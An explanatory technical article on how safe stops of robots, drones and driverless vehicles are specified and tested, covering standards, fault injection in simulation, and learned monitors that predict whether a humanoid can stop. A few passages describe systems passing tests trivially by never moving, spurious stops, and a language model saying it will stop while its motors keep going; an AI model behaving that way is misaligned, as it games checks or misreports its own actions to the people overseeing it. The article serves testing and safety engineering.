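ISO is drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It covers industrial robots that move on the ground and need active control to stay balanced, whether they use legs, wheels or something else. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. A planned second part will cover installing these robots in particular applications.

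Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication around mid-2028.

ISO's public abstract sets out the scope but gives no requirements for stopping. The best indication comes from Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group and told MIT Technology Review that it wants to standardise the goal, not the way to reach it. This is sensible, because a robot balancing on two wheels can't stop in the same way as one with legs. But it makes good tests essential, and Prather and Keller wrote in September 2025 that no standard test of a humanoid's balance existed.

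Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in March that a Chinese humanoid standard requires a robot to enter a "minimum risk condition", such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms, when it loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. Both responses are reasonable for a robot with two feet on the ground and a working balance controller, but a robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety.

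### How drones end a flight

ISO's draft excludes airborne robots, which need a different set of responses. A drone can stop moving in the air, but only for as long as its battery lasts. Autopilot software typically offers four actions:

- *Hold*: a drone with several rotors hovers where it is, while a fixed-wing aircraft circles.
- *Return*: it climbs high enough to clear obstacles, flies to its launch point or another prepared place, and lands.
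- *Land*: it descends where it is.
- *Flight termination*: it gives up controlled flight, usually by stopping the motors, and releases a parachute if it has one.

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the operator assign actions to particular failures. A lost radio link commonly leads to a short hold, in case the link recovers, and then a return. A low battery can trigger a warning, then a return and, if the charge keeps falling, a landing. A drone that has lost its position estimate can't navigate back, so it has to land or switch to manual control by a pilot. Termination is for a drone that is out of control or about to leave its permitted flight area. If several failures occur together, PX4 takes the most severe of their assigned actions.

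Whether a drone should return home depends partly on how long its battery will last. Suppose a drone is 1.5 km from home at a height of 60 metres, flies at 10 metres per second and descends at 1.5 metres per second. In still air it needs 150 seconds to get back and 40 to come down, 190 in all. If it has 240 seconds of power left, it should return. Against a headwind of 5 metres per second, the same trip takes 340 seconds, and the battery would run out while the drone was still 300 metres from home, so it should land somewhere closer. A fixed battery percentage would trigger the same action in both cases, so the autopilot needs to estimate the time to get home and land, and update that estimate as the wind changes.

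Losing satellite positioning makes hovering unreliable too. The drone can still keep itself level and measure its height with a pressure sensor, but it drifts with the wind. At 5 metres per second it moves 300 metres in a minute, so it could drift over a road while waiting for the signal to return. If it descends immediately from 60 metres, it takes 40 seconds to land and may drift 200 metres. A camera that tracks the ground can reduce the drift, provided the same fault hasn't affected it.

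The safest choice depends on what is below the drone. Landing at once is usually better than a long flight home with a damaged motor if the drone is over an empty field. Over a crowd, a few more seconds of flight may be worth the risk if the drone is still controllable. The EU's product rules for several classes of small drone similarly require that a drone that loses its link has a reliable and predictable way to recover it or to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground.

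Flight termination is a drone's closest equivalent to a category 0 stop, and the most dangerous option for anyone underneath. Without air resistance, a 2 kg drone falling from 60 metres would hit the ground at 34 metres per second with nearly 1,200 joules of energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces that to 25 joules, but the descent then takes about 12 seconds, during which a wind of 5 metres per second would carry the drone 60 metres sideways. Termination can still be right if the drone is heading for an airport or a town and nobody can regain control, but the operator has to do it while the drone is still over empty ground.

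The choice is easier if the operator has picked landing places before take-off. The autopilot can keep checking which of them the drone can reach on its remaining charge, much as Pek and Althoff's car always keeps a verified stopping path. If the AI planner fails, the drone can fly to one of them without using its camera to find clear ground. It still needs to know its position, and a place that was empty at take-off may have people on it by the time the drone arrives.

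## How is a safe stop tested in simulation?

To test a safe stop in simulation, an engineer has to specify what happens before the fault, the fault itself, and what counts as success. Defining success takes the most care, because a vehicle can stop smoothly and still leave someone in danger.

### A van loses its lidar

Suppose a driverless delivery van, six metres long, loses its lidar in a town. A complete description of the test covers five things:

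- *Initial state.* The van is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the middle of its lane, half full of parcels, and all its software is working.
- *Road.* The road is straight, level and dry. A pedestrian crossing begins 120 metres ahead and is 4 metres wide.
- *Other traffic.* A car follows 40 metres behind at the same speed, and a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing.
- *Fault.* Five seconds into the run, when the van has covered 75 metres, the lidar stops sending data for good. It gives no error message.
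- *Time limit.* The run ends 25 seconds after the fault.

The form of the simulated fault matters as much as its timing. A timer that checks for missing data would detect a lidar that stops sending, but not one that keeps sending its last image of an empty road.

The software also needs time to settle before the simulator introduces a fault. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a driverless racing car's software. The module that estimates the car's position needs about a second to start, so the simulator supplies the true position for the first three seconds and ignores any errors the software reports in that time. A fault that starts and ends within those three seconds would not test the safe stop.

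### The pass conditions

The van passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its monitor detects the fault within 0.3 seconds.
2. It comes to a standstill within 6 seconds of the fault.
3. It hits nobody and nothing, and nobody hits it.
4. It ends up entirely inside its lane or a parking bay, and clear of the crossing.
5. It stays there until someone releases it.

Engineers can write the first three as a timed logical rule, which a program then checks against the record of each run:

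□ ( f → ( ◇[0, 0.3] m ∧ ◇[0, 6] (v = 0) ∧ □[0, 25] (g > 0) ) )

- □ means "always", and □[0, 25] means "at every moment of the next 25 seconds".
- f is true at the instant when the simulator injects the fault.
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- ◇[0, 0.3] means "at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds".
- m is true once the monitor has reported the fault.
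- ∧ means "and".
- v is the van's speed.
- g is the smallest gap, in metres, between the van and any person, vehicle or object.

Suppose the monitor reports the missing data after 0.25 seconds, and the brakes act another 0.25 seconds later, slowing the van at 4 m/s². The van stops 4.25 seconds after the fault. It has travelled 35.6 metres in that time, and its front is 9.4 metres short of the crossing.

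Whether the car behind hits the van depends on how soon and how hard the simulated driver brakes. In its rules for vehicles that turn into traffic, the European Commission assumes that approaching drivers take 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². With those figures, the following car needs 60 metres to stop from the moment the van's brake lights come on. The van needs 28.1 metres from the same moment, so the gap shrinks from 40 metres to 8.1 and the van passes the test.

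If the car had been only 25 metres behind, it would have hit the van. But a driver who braked at 6 m/s² could have stopped in time from just over 13 metres behind. Engineers should set the assumed braking rate before they run the test, because they may be tempted to raise it after a failure.

The values of v and g must come from the simulator, not from the van's sensors. A van that has lost track of its position may calculate that it is in its lane when it is standing on the pavement. Lambertini's team uses the car's true position from the simulator for every test that depends on where the car is.

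The last two conditions need more judgement. The tester has to mark acceptable stopping areas on a map because, as SAE pointed out, the UN regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. To check that the van stays stopped, the tester can restore the simulated lidar data ten seconds after the stop, or repeat the run on a slope and cut the main power. The van fails if it drives off as soon as the data return, unless the manufacturer treats the van's self-check as a release, which the wording of the EU regulation appears to allow.

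### How one scenario becomes hundreds of runs

A single pass shows only that the van can stop under those exact conditions. The engineer therefore changes a few of them and runs every combination:

- four speeds: 10, 12.5, 15 and 17.5 metres per second
- five fault times: 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds
- four roads: dry, wet, downhill and curved
- four kinds of following traffic: none, or a car 15, 25 or 40 metres behind

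Together these make 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 320 runs.

Small changes can reverse the result. If the lidar fails at 6 seconds instead of 5, the van starts 15 metres further along and the same stop leaves it across the crossing. Braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 4 would take it just past, provided the pedestrian has not stepped out, but a fallback controller with a fixed braking rate can't brake more gently.

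Other failures show that the test needs changing. On a wet road where no vehicle could brake harder than 2.5 m/s², the van needs at least 6.5 seconds to stop, so it misses the 6-second deadline. The deadline should therefore depend on the grip available.

Random sensor noise can also make two runs with identical settings end differently. The European Commission requires manufacturers to be able to repeat such random simulations exactly. In practice, the program stores the number that started its random sequence, so an engineer can replay a failure and see what caused it.

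A set of simulated tests can include every value of every setting without including every combination. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports more than 1,000 simulated runs of emergency braking and evasive steering. The runs varied the car's speed, the starting distance, and the speed, approach angle and moment of appearance of a pedestrian or cyclist. The paper reports 100% coverage because each value of each setting appeared at least once.

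However, their settings had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which makes 15,120 combinations. A thousand runs can cover only about 7% of them, and nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for a perfect score. Their other measure is more informative. They tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as a high speed with little time to react.

A language model wrote the simulation code for the test scenarios from written descriptions of hazards. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax and 91.5% matched the description, so about 17 did not test what the engineers had asked for. A scenario that runs but tests the wrong thing is worse than one that crashes, because the error can go unnoticed. For instance, if the code for a van's test leaves out the pedestrian, the van passes and nobody has a reason to check the code.

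### Runs without a fault

A van can satisfy most of the rule by already standing still when the fault occurs, and it can easily avoid danger by never setting off. The engineer therefore also needs control runs, in which the lidar keeps working and the van has to complete the journey. These runs have no fault time to vary, so the other settings give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 runs. Any minimal risk manoeuvre in a control run is a spurious stop.

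The EU regulation also requires approval tests to confirm that a vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres. A separate test checks that the vehicle doesn't brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

The best control runs include harmless faults, because a monitor that works correctly with a perfect signal may still trigger an unnecessary stop after a brief glitch. The racing team's scenarios include small sensor delays and stray readings that the software should handle without stopping. For the van, a similar test could leave out a single lidar image.

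Control runs catch a badly set monitor, but they can't show that false alarms are rare. The 64 runs last about 30 seconds each, or about 32 minutes in total, and a monitor that raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would almost certainly pass them all.

### From a model to the real hardware

Engineers usually run the same scenario at several levels, replacing more of the simulation with real parts at each level. The EU regulation defines the main levels.

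*Model-in-the-loop* testing runs a simplified model of the controller on an ordinary computer. The model is quick to change and good for finding faulty logic, such as a fallback controller that brakes without checking for the crossing. It is of little use for testing timing, because it may detect the fault instantly.

*Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the actual code, or something very close to it, on an ordinary computer. It can find mistakes in the program, such as a timer set to 300 seconds instead of 300 milliseconds. The racing team tests this way and can run the simulation at two to four times real speed, depending on the computer and on whether the position module is running. At three times real speed, the 384 runs for the van would take just over an hour instead of 3.2 hours. But if the team speeds up the simulation further, the software falls behind and the results become inconsistent.

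*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the vehicle's real computer, or another real part, to the simulated world. The van's computer receives artificial lidar data through its normal sockets and sends its brake commands back to the simulator. This can show that a busy processor reports the fault after 0.35 seconds instead of 0.25, which turns a pass into a fail. The simulation must run in real time, and each test bench can do only one run at a time.

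*Vehicle-in-the-loop* testing puts the whole vehicle on a test track or bench and adds virtual traffic. A real van can brake on an empty track while a simulated car follows it, so a collision damages nothing.

A stop also needs *closed-loop* testing at every level, which means that the simulated world responds to what the vehicle does. In an open-loop test, the van might drive through a recording of real traffic. If the van stopped, the recorded driver behind would keep going and pass straight through it, so the test would not show whether a real driver could have stopped.

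### Where to inject the fault

Engineers can conveniently inject a fault into software by altering the messages that pass between its parts. Lambertini's team built a module that intercepts these messages and forwards them unchanged until a test calls for a fault. It can then delay or block a message, multiply a value, add a constant error, repeat an old value or add random noise. The other parts run as usual, so the engineers don't have to rewrite them for each test.

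A *sensor* fault, like the silent lidar, tests the whole chain from detection to standstill, but only if the simulator alters the sensor data. If the engineer just sets a variable called "lidar failed", the monitor has nothing to detect, and the van meets the 0.3-second limit whether or not the monitor works.

A *perception* fault is an error in how the vehicle's software interprets good sensor data. The simulator might delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects while the lidar and cameras keep working. The test then shows whether an independent safety monitor would catch the mistake. If that monitor uses its own radar, the simulator must leave the radar data unchanged. Otherwise the test hides the pedestrian from the monitor too, which this fault wouldn't do in the real van.

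To create a planning fault, the simulator can freeze the planner, delay its output or replace that output with an instruction to accelerate. Lambertini's team tests the complete loss of the racing car's main controller, after which a backup controller can take over and stop the car. For severe faults like this one, the team switches off every check except whether the car stops within the track.

An *actuator* fault leaves the decisions correct but changes what the vehicle can do. The brakes might deliver half their normal force, or the steering might stick. The European Commission requires the minimal risk manoeuvre to account for the remaining braking and steering performance. A test should therefore check that the van measures its weakened braking and adapts the stop to it.

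The racing team also makes a fault more severe step by step until the stop fails. In one scenario, the car begins to overtake at 270 km/h and loses its satellite and optical position measurements. The simulator also delays the car's motion-sensor data and lidar-based position estimate by 0.1 seconds. The car wobbles, finishes overtaking and stops safely. When the simulator delays the lidar estimate by 0.5 seconds, the car hits its opponent and leaves the track. At 270 km/h, the car travels 37.5 metres in 0.5 seconds. The simulator doesn't reproduce lidar or camera data, so the team can delay a position estimate but can't test how the software handles a dirty lens.

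Simulation can also help judge a stop that has already happened. During a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, the team's car lost its motion-sensor data for 0.4 seconds. Its lidar-based position estimate drifted off the track, so the software rejected it and stopped the car. The team recreated the fault in simulation and let the simulated car continue. It strayed only slightly from its true course before the uncertainty in its position passed the safety threshold and triggered a stop. If the lidar estimate had recovered before then, the car could have stayed in the race. The team uses such tests to weigh the drawbacks of a needless stop against the risk of a crash.

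### Injecting false perceptions

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) studies perception faults on a larger scale. It uses "hallucination" for any false picture of the surroundings, whatever its cause, that reaches the car's control software. The simulated car approaches a junction without traffic lights and has to find a gap between five vehicles that have the right of way.

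The team injected six kinds of hallucination: hiding a vehicle, adding one that did not exist, blanking out part of the view, shifting vehicles along the road, rotating their positions around the car, and delaying the whole picture. It ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 of them without any injected fault.

With the injection module on, the odds of a collision (the number of runs with one divided by the number without) were 3.09 times as high as in the baseline runs, where about 1% ended in a collision. The results for each kind were:

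| Hallucination | Collision odds compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Hidden vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | 4.92 times |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Delayed picture | 1.81 times |
| Shifted distances | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

A phantom vehicle more than doubled the odds, though it might be expected only to make the car more cautious. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

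Some of the results depend on the junction. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. All the traffic came from the left, so mirroring the junction might well reverse the result, which is a good reason to vary the road even in a study of perception.

The averages also understate how dangerous a hallucination is when it occurs, because they include many runs without one. In half of the test conditions, each run had a single chance of a lasting hallucination, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs had one.

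That makes another of the study's findings hard to accept. In the same group of runs, the car's closest approach to another vehicle was on average 1.73 metres shorter than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If only 18% of the runs contained a hallucination, each hallucination would have had to shorten the distance by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the whole baseline distance. The collision results don't have this problem, since they barely changed when hallucinations were rare. Something besides the hallucinations probably differed between these runs and the baseline runs, so a control run should keep the injection module switched on and forwarding the data unchanged, as the racing team's module does by default.

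Nascimento and colleagues measured collisions and distances but not safe stops. A run could end with the car crossing, colliding or waiting indefinitely for a gap, and they did not assess whether the waiting car stood somewhere safe. Their method could be used to test safe stops if it also had a safety monitor, a fallback controller and conditions that the end state must meet.

### A driver who has to take over

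Some automated cars ask a human driver to take over before they stop by themselves. Engineers test this by putting a person in a driving simulator, which the EU regulation calls *driver-in-the-loop* testing. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, used a fixed simulator with a gaming steering wheel and pedals.

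In Patel and Jung's scenario, the car is changing lanes on a motorway when the lane markings disappear. It warns the driver after 6.04 seconds and asks them to take over at 7.96 seconds. A response counts as late if it takes more than 1.77 seconds. The car left its lane in 28 of 50 test cases, and the driver kept control in the other 22.

Drivers who took over quickly did not always keep the car in its lane. In one case the driver took over after 1.16 seconds but turned the wheel by 32 degrees, and the car left its lane 1.28 seconds later. In another, the driver took 2.77 seconds but turned the wheel by only 3 degrees and stayed in the lane. A pass condition based only on takeover speed would have given the wrong result in both cases.

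The paper also gives probabilities for different driver errors, but they are unusable. The formula swaps the numerator and denominator, which produces one probability of 1.67, above the maximum possible value of 1. Correcting the formula would not fix the analysis, because the paper lists eight misjudgements among only two late takeovers that ended in a lane departure.

Patel and Jung include the safe stop only as a checklist item. If the driver does not respond, the car should keep to its lane and stop at the side of the road, but they report no results for this. The driver took over in all five cases they describe in detail. An unresponsive driver would be interesting to test because the car prompts the driver to take over when it can't find the lane markings, and it would then have to stay in its lane without them. Any such study should include a driver who never responds as a standard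 case.

### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation sorts test scenarios into nominal ones, critical ones (such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras) and *failure scenarios*, in which part of the driving system or the vehicle fails. The manufacturer has to work out which failures matter. One accepted method is to consider what would happen if each component failed, and another is to start from an accident and trace its possible causes.

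To check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit, the approval authority then applies the signals that the faulty unit would produce, which amounts to fault injection. The model report for these tests refers to "single failure", so the assessment of combined faults depends mostly on the manufacturer's own analysis. The authority also checks situations in which nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator.

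Simulation can support the approval but not replace physical tests. The regulation sets a minimum list of track or road tests, and the authority must carry out or witness those that apply to the vehicle. The list ranges from lane keeping to toll stations but mentions the minimal risk manoeuvre only once, for vehicles that change lanes during the manoeuvre. The authority can add tests and induce faults during them.

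The regulation allows a vehicle to exceed its 4 m/s² target after a severe failure, so a test program should flag a stop at 5 m/s² for someone to examine rather than fail it automatically. The performance requirements set no deadline for detecting a fault, so the manufacturer has to set limits like the van's 0.3 seconds from its safety analysis.

The UN drafters used the same figure. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they proposed removing the square brackets, which mark undecided text, around a 4 m/s² threshold in an annex of the global technical regulation. Amendments submitted in June, shortly before the vote, changed the same part of the annex again. The GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions "deceleration limits" there but gives no number, so a manufacturer should take the limit from the adopted text, not the May proposal. The June amendments would also require manufacturers to document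 what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are.

The global regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its drafters have been reluctant to set a minimum number of tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. The proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, and it drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a valet-parking system and a motorway lorry, but two manufacturers could run very different numbers of tests and both call them sufficient.

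The ISO 23793-1 tests cover straight and in-lane stops, so they would suit the van's basic stop in its lane but not a version in which it pulls into a parking bay.

### Robots that act on a language model's plans

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a series of steps. Others use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A safety test for such a robot can check two different things: whether it refuses a dangerous instruction, and whether it can stop a harmless task that becomes dangerous partway through.

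In a refusal test, a kitchen robot might be told to put a metal fork in the microwave. It passes if it declines. This is worth testing, but the robot is standing still with empty hands when it decides, so the test doesn't measure its ability to stop.

To test stopping, the engineer could ask the robot to carry a pan of hot water to the sink and have a child reach into its path halfway there. The robot must meet much the same conditions as the van: detect the hand in time, stop in time, touch nobody, keep the pan level and stay still until someone releases it. Cutting the power might pass a simple check that the robot has stopped moving, but it would fail this test if the pan tipped.

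The test must score the robot's movement separately from the model's words, because a model can output "I will stop now" while the motors continue to carry out the last command. The model may also respond too slowly. If it takes two seconds to produce a new plan while the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the pan travels half a metre. A separate controller that reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops the arm in another 0.15 would limit the movement to about 4 centimetres.

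The same scenario should therefore run at least three times: with the model working normally, with its output frozen, and with its output replaced by an instruction to continue. If the robot stops only in the first run, its safety depends on the model working normally. The test also needs a control run without the child, because a robot that leaves the pan unattended whenever a shadow crosses the worktop is also unsafe.

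## How can simulation find the states from which a stop would fail?

An engineer chose the starting conditions for the van's 320 test runs in advance. But a real stop can begin at any moment, and a humanoid carrying a box across a room passes through thousands of postures. Its monitor must identify those from which the fallback controller can still stop safely. Nobody can list these states by hand, so engineers simulate stops from a sample of states and train a program to predict whether a stop would succeed from the others.

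### The probability that a stop succeeds

A stop succeeds if the machine reaches the safe end state in time and does no harm on the way. Control engineers call this a *reach-avoid* problem, because the machine has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. Sun and colleagues write the chance of success as

V_stop(x) = Pr( for some T ≤ T_max: x_T ∈ X_terminal, and x_t ∈ X_safe for all t from 0 to T | x₀ = x )

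- x is the state in which the stop begins.
- T_max is the time limit.
- X_terminal is the set of safe end states, which for their humanoid means the standing pose.
- X_safe is the set of states in which the robot is balanced, has not hit anything and is within its joint limits.

A stop fails if the robot hits a shelf before reaching the standing pose, or if it is still swaying when the time runs out. Friction, motor response and disturbances vary from one stop to the next, so each state has a probability of a successful stop. Engineers choose a threshold α for that probability. With α at 0.95, a state counts as stoppable if at least 95% of stops from it would succeed.

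V_stop is specific to one fallback controller. Suppose a robot has its hands under a shelf. A controller that raises the arms straight into the end pose hits the shelf, so V_stop is close to 0. A controller that first draws the hands back might succeed nearly every time from the same state. A low value therefore means that this controller would fail, not that every controller would. Engineers also have to repeat the analysis whenever they change the fallback controller, even if they have improved it.

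The monitor for the car approaching a lorry could calculate whether a stop would fail from a speed and a distance, but no such formula exists for a humanoid. A robot with 29 joints has 29 joint angles and 29 joint speeds. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁸ combinations, without counting the position and tilt of the body.

### Training a monitor on simulated stops

Sun's team built a monitor for a Unitree G1 that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. Their method, PRISM, covers only the states that occur during this task. It works in rounds:

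1. The robot performs the task three times while a computer records its states.
2. The simulator loads a sample of those states, evenly spaced in time, and runs the fallback controller from each one. The state gets the label "stoppable" if the robot reaches the standing pose, and "unstoppable" if it falls or hits something.
3. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state.
4. The program tests the network on a fixed set of labelled states and finds where its errors are largest.
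5. The robot performs the task three more times. The program samples densely from the parts of the task where it expects large errors and sparsely from the rest. It labels the new states, adds them to the old ones and retrains the network.

The last two steps then repeat. Step 5 involves some guesswork, because the program's error on a new state is unknown until the stop has been simulated. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they carry over the errors from the fixed set to the new states.

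Each state gets only one simulated stop, which shows success or failure but not a probability. The network can still learn probabilities from many similar states. For each state it outputs a number q, and training minimises the average of

−[ y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q) ]

where y is 1 for a successful stop and 0 for a failed one. If eight out of ten similar states led to a successful stop, the average is lowest at q = 0.8, which is the right answer.

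However, Sun's team also weighted the two labels differently, because there were more stoppable states than unstoppable ones. This shifts the best value of q. For instance, if 70% of the states are stoppable and the weights make both groups count equally, a state with a true success rate of 0.7 gets an output of 0.5. The output still ranks states from worse to better, but it no longer equals V_stop in the formula.

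The fallback controller had learned to reach the standing pose without any information about the robot's surroundings. In most of the failures, the robot stayed on its feet, typically standing still and hitting something with its upper body as it moved its arms into the pose. The outcome was therefore almost the same every time, even when the team varied the simulated physics, so the team ran each stop only once.

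### Did choosing the states carefully help?

The simulation results compare PRISM with uniform sampling, which takes states at even intervals throughout:

| Sampling | Runs of the task | Labelled states | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, at the start | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| PRISM, after 9 rounds | 30 | 4,332 | 93.2% | 73.5% |
| PRISM, after 17 rounds | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
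| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

The most important errors are false-safe ones, in which the monitor classifies a state as stoppable when a stop from it would fail. With about the same number of labelled states, PRISM missed 12.1% of the unstoppable states and uniform sampling missed 21.7%. With 12,564 states, uniform sampling did slightly better than PRISM, which needed about 42% fewer simulated stops.

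In the comparison at equal size, PRISM's 7,339 states came from 54 runs of the task and the 7,212 uniform ones from only 30, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more runs. Another of the team's experiments supports this. Sampling the same runs three times as densely, which increased the number of states from 2,624 to 7,864, raised the share of unstoppable states recognised only from 82.5% to 84.6%. PRISM was also behind uniform sampling after 30 runs, although it had fewer labelled states. A test with about 7,300 states spread evenly over all 54 runs would separate the effect of more runs from the effect of how PRISM chooses states, but the study doesn't include one.

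Unstoppable states were also common in this task, making up about 28% of the uniformly sampled states, so uniform sampling found plenty of them. Targeted sampling should matter more for a robot whose stops fail from only one state in a thousand.

Sun and colleagues propose that the robot start a stop whenever the monitor's predicted chance of success falls below the threshold. But the danger signals came mostly during picking and placing, and the predicted chance of success was mostly high during walking. A robot that followed this rule strictly would probably stop each time it reached for the object, which it must do to complete its task. If the monitor reacted a little late, the stop would also begin in a state from which it was likely to fail.

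The monitor may therefore be more useful for showing engineers where the fallback controller needs work, which in this case is in taking account of the cart. The team suggests using the failures this way and adding a recovery controller that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

### Choosing the threshold

A more cautious monitor misses fewer unstoppable states but raises more false alarms. At a cautious setting, Sun's monitor correctly classified 99.4% of the unstoppable states but only 62.1% of the stoppable ones, and raised false alarms for the other 37.9%. At a middle setting, it correctly classified about 94% of each. At the least cautious setting, it correctly classified 98.9% of the stoppable states but missed more than 18% of the unstoppable ones.

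The paper gives these settings as α = 0.47, 0.53 and 0.57, but the results contradict its definition of α. Under that definition, a higher α requires a higher chance of success and should make the monitor more cautious, yet in the results it makes the monitor less cautious. The results most likely use the predicted chance of failure instead, since the paper's plot of the monitor's score over a whole task run also treats "unsafe" as the positive direction. A threshold copied from the results into a monitor built from the definition would have the opposite of the intended effect.

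Between the settings of 0.47 and 0.57, the share of stoppable states recognised rises by 37 percentage points, so more than a third of the stoppable states have scores in that narrow band. The team found that repeated stops from the same state nearly always end the same way, whereas stops from these states would fail about half the time if the scores were true probabilities. The scores are therefore better understood as a ranking, and the threshold has to be set by testing rather than by choosing an acceptable risk, such as 5%.

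### What the "real-world" figures measure

The team also trained a monitor on states from the physical G1 and tested it on five task runs not used in training. It correctly classified 94.1% of the unstoppable states and 70.0% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues' project website presents the first figure as "real-world unsafe accuracy".

The fallback controller ran only in the simulator, so the stops were simulated from real starting states. The obstacles were also partly virtual. An augmented-reality headset projected the virtual workspace onto the real scene so the team could check for collisions in simulation without the robot hitting anything. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the monitor predicts the simulated outcome from a real starting state. If the simulator is wrong about a stop, the label is wrong too, and a prediction that matches the label still counts as correct.

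With uniform sampling and a similar number of real states, the monitor recognised 88.7% of the unstoppable states and 82.2% of the stoppable ones. With PRISM, it recognised 94.1% and 70.0%. Moving the threshold can produce a similar trade-off without improving the monitor, so these figures do not show that PRISM learned more from the real data. A fairer comparison would adjust both monitors to raise the same number of false alarms, then count the unstoppable states each one missed.

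Five runs are also a small test. Each run contains thousands of states, but neighbouring states are nearly identical, so if the monitor is wrong about one state in a grasp, it is probably wrong about the next hundred as well.

### Stop or fall?

Sun's monitor can warn that a stop would fail but provides no alternative if the stop command has already arrived. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system called Safe-Stop that provides one. When the command arrives, two estimators assess whether a stop is still feasible. If both indicate that it is, the robot carries out a learned stop. Otherwise, it damps its joints and goes down to the ground.

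The first estimator learns from the results of actual attempts by the stop controller, much as Sun's monitor does. The second learns from a calculation known as a Hamilton-Jacobi backup, which works backwards from the end of a movement. In its usual form, the value of a state is

V(x) = min( g(x), max( l(x), V(x′) ) )

In this equation, g is the margin before something harmful happens, l becomes positive once the robot is in the safe end state, and x′ is the state that follows x. The maximum requires the robot either to be in the end state already or to be able to reach it from the next state. The minimum ensures that reaching the end state doesn't cancel out harm on the way. A positive value indicates that the robot can reach the end state safely. The value gives the estimator more to learn from than a simple success or failure, because it distinguishes a robot that nearly fell from one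 that was never in danger.

Requiring both estimators to agree that a state is stoppable reduces false-safe errors if they make different mistakes. If each misclassifies 10% of unstoppable states as stoppable, and their errors are independent, both do so for only 1%. Two estimators trained in the same simulator probably share some errors, so the real reduction would be smaller. But if each recognises only 90% of stoppable states, again with independent errors, both recognise only 81%, and the robot would go down unnecessarily in the other 19%.

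Unnecessary falls cost much more here than false alarms do for Sun's monitor, where the robot merely stops too early. Whether to attempt a doubtful stop depends on how much worse a failed stop is than a damped fall. If a successful stop does no harm, the robot should attempt it when

p > 1 − D/F

where p is the chance of success, D is the harm done by a damped fall and F is the harm done by a failed stop. If a failed stop does twice as much harm as a damped fall, the stop is worth attempting at any chance above 50%. If it does only a tenth more harm, the figure drops to about 9%. In the SafeFall simulations, a robot that held a standing pose as it fell hit the ground with almost the same peak force as one that damped its joints, although it hit its head or hands more often. On that evidence, demanding that two estimators agree may be too cautious, at least when nobody is standing nearby.

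Safe-Stop's stop controller and estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing before the stop, so they can serve many tasks without retraining. This is an advantage over PRISM's monitor, which is specific to one task in one workspace. But most of the failures in the G1 study were collisions with nearby objects, and an estimator can predict those only if it also receives the objects' positions.

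### Searching for the likeliest failure

Both methods start from states that the robot visits and check what would happen if it stopped there. *Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for a sequence of events that makes the machine fail. At each step of the simulation, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction, and it learns which choices lead to a failure.

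An opponent that could apply any disturbance could always make the robot fail, so the method looks for the most probable failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the opponent a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure. If the run ends without one, the paper subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance by which the run missed failure. At every step before the end, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, which is more negative for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the opponent learns to prefer the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

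For example, a humanoid's stop might fail after one violent push, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or after three small pushes in a row, which each have a probability of 1 in 10. The three small pushes together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search ranks them above the violent push. An engineer who tested only single pushes would miss the three-push failure.

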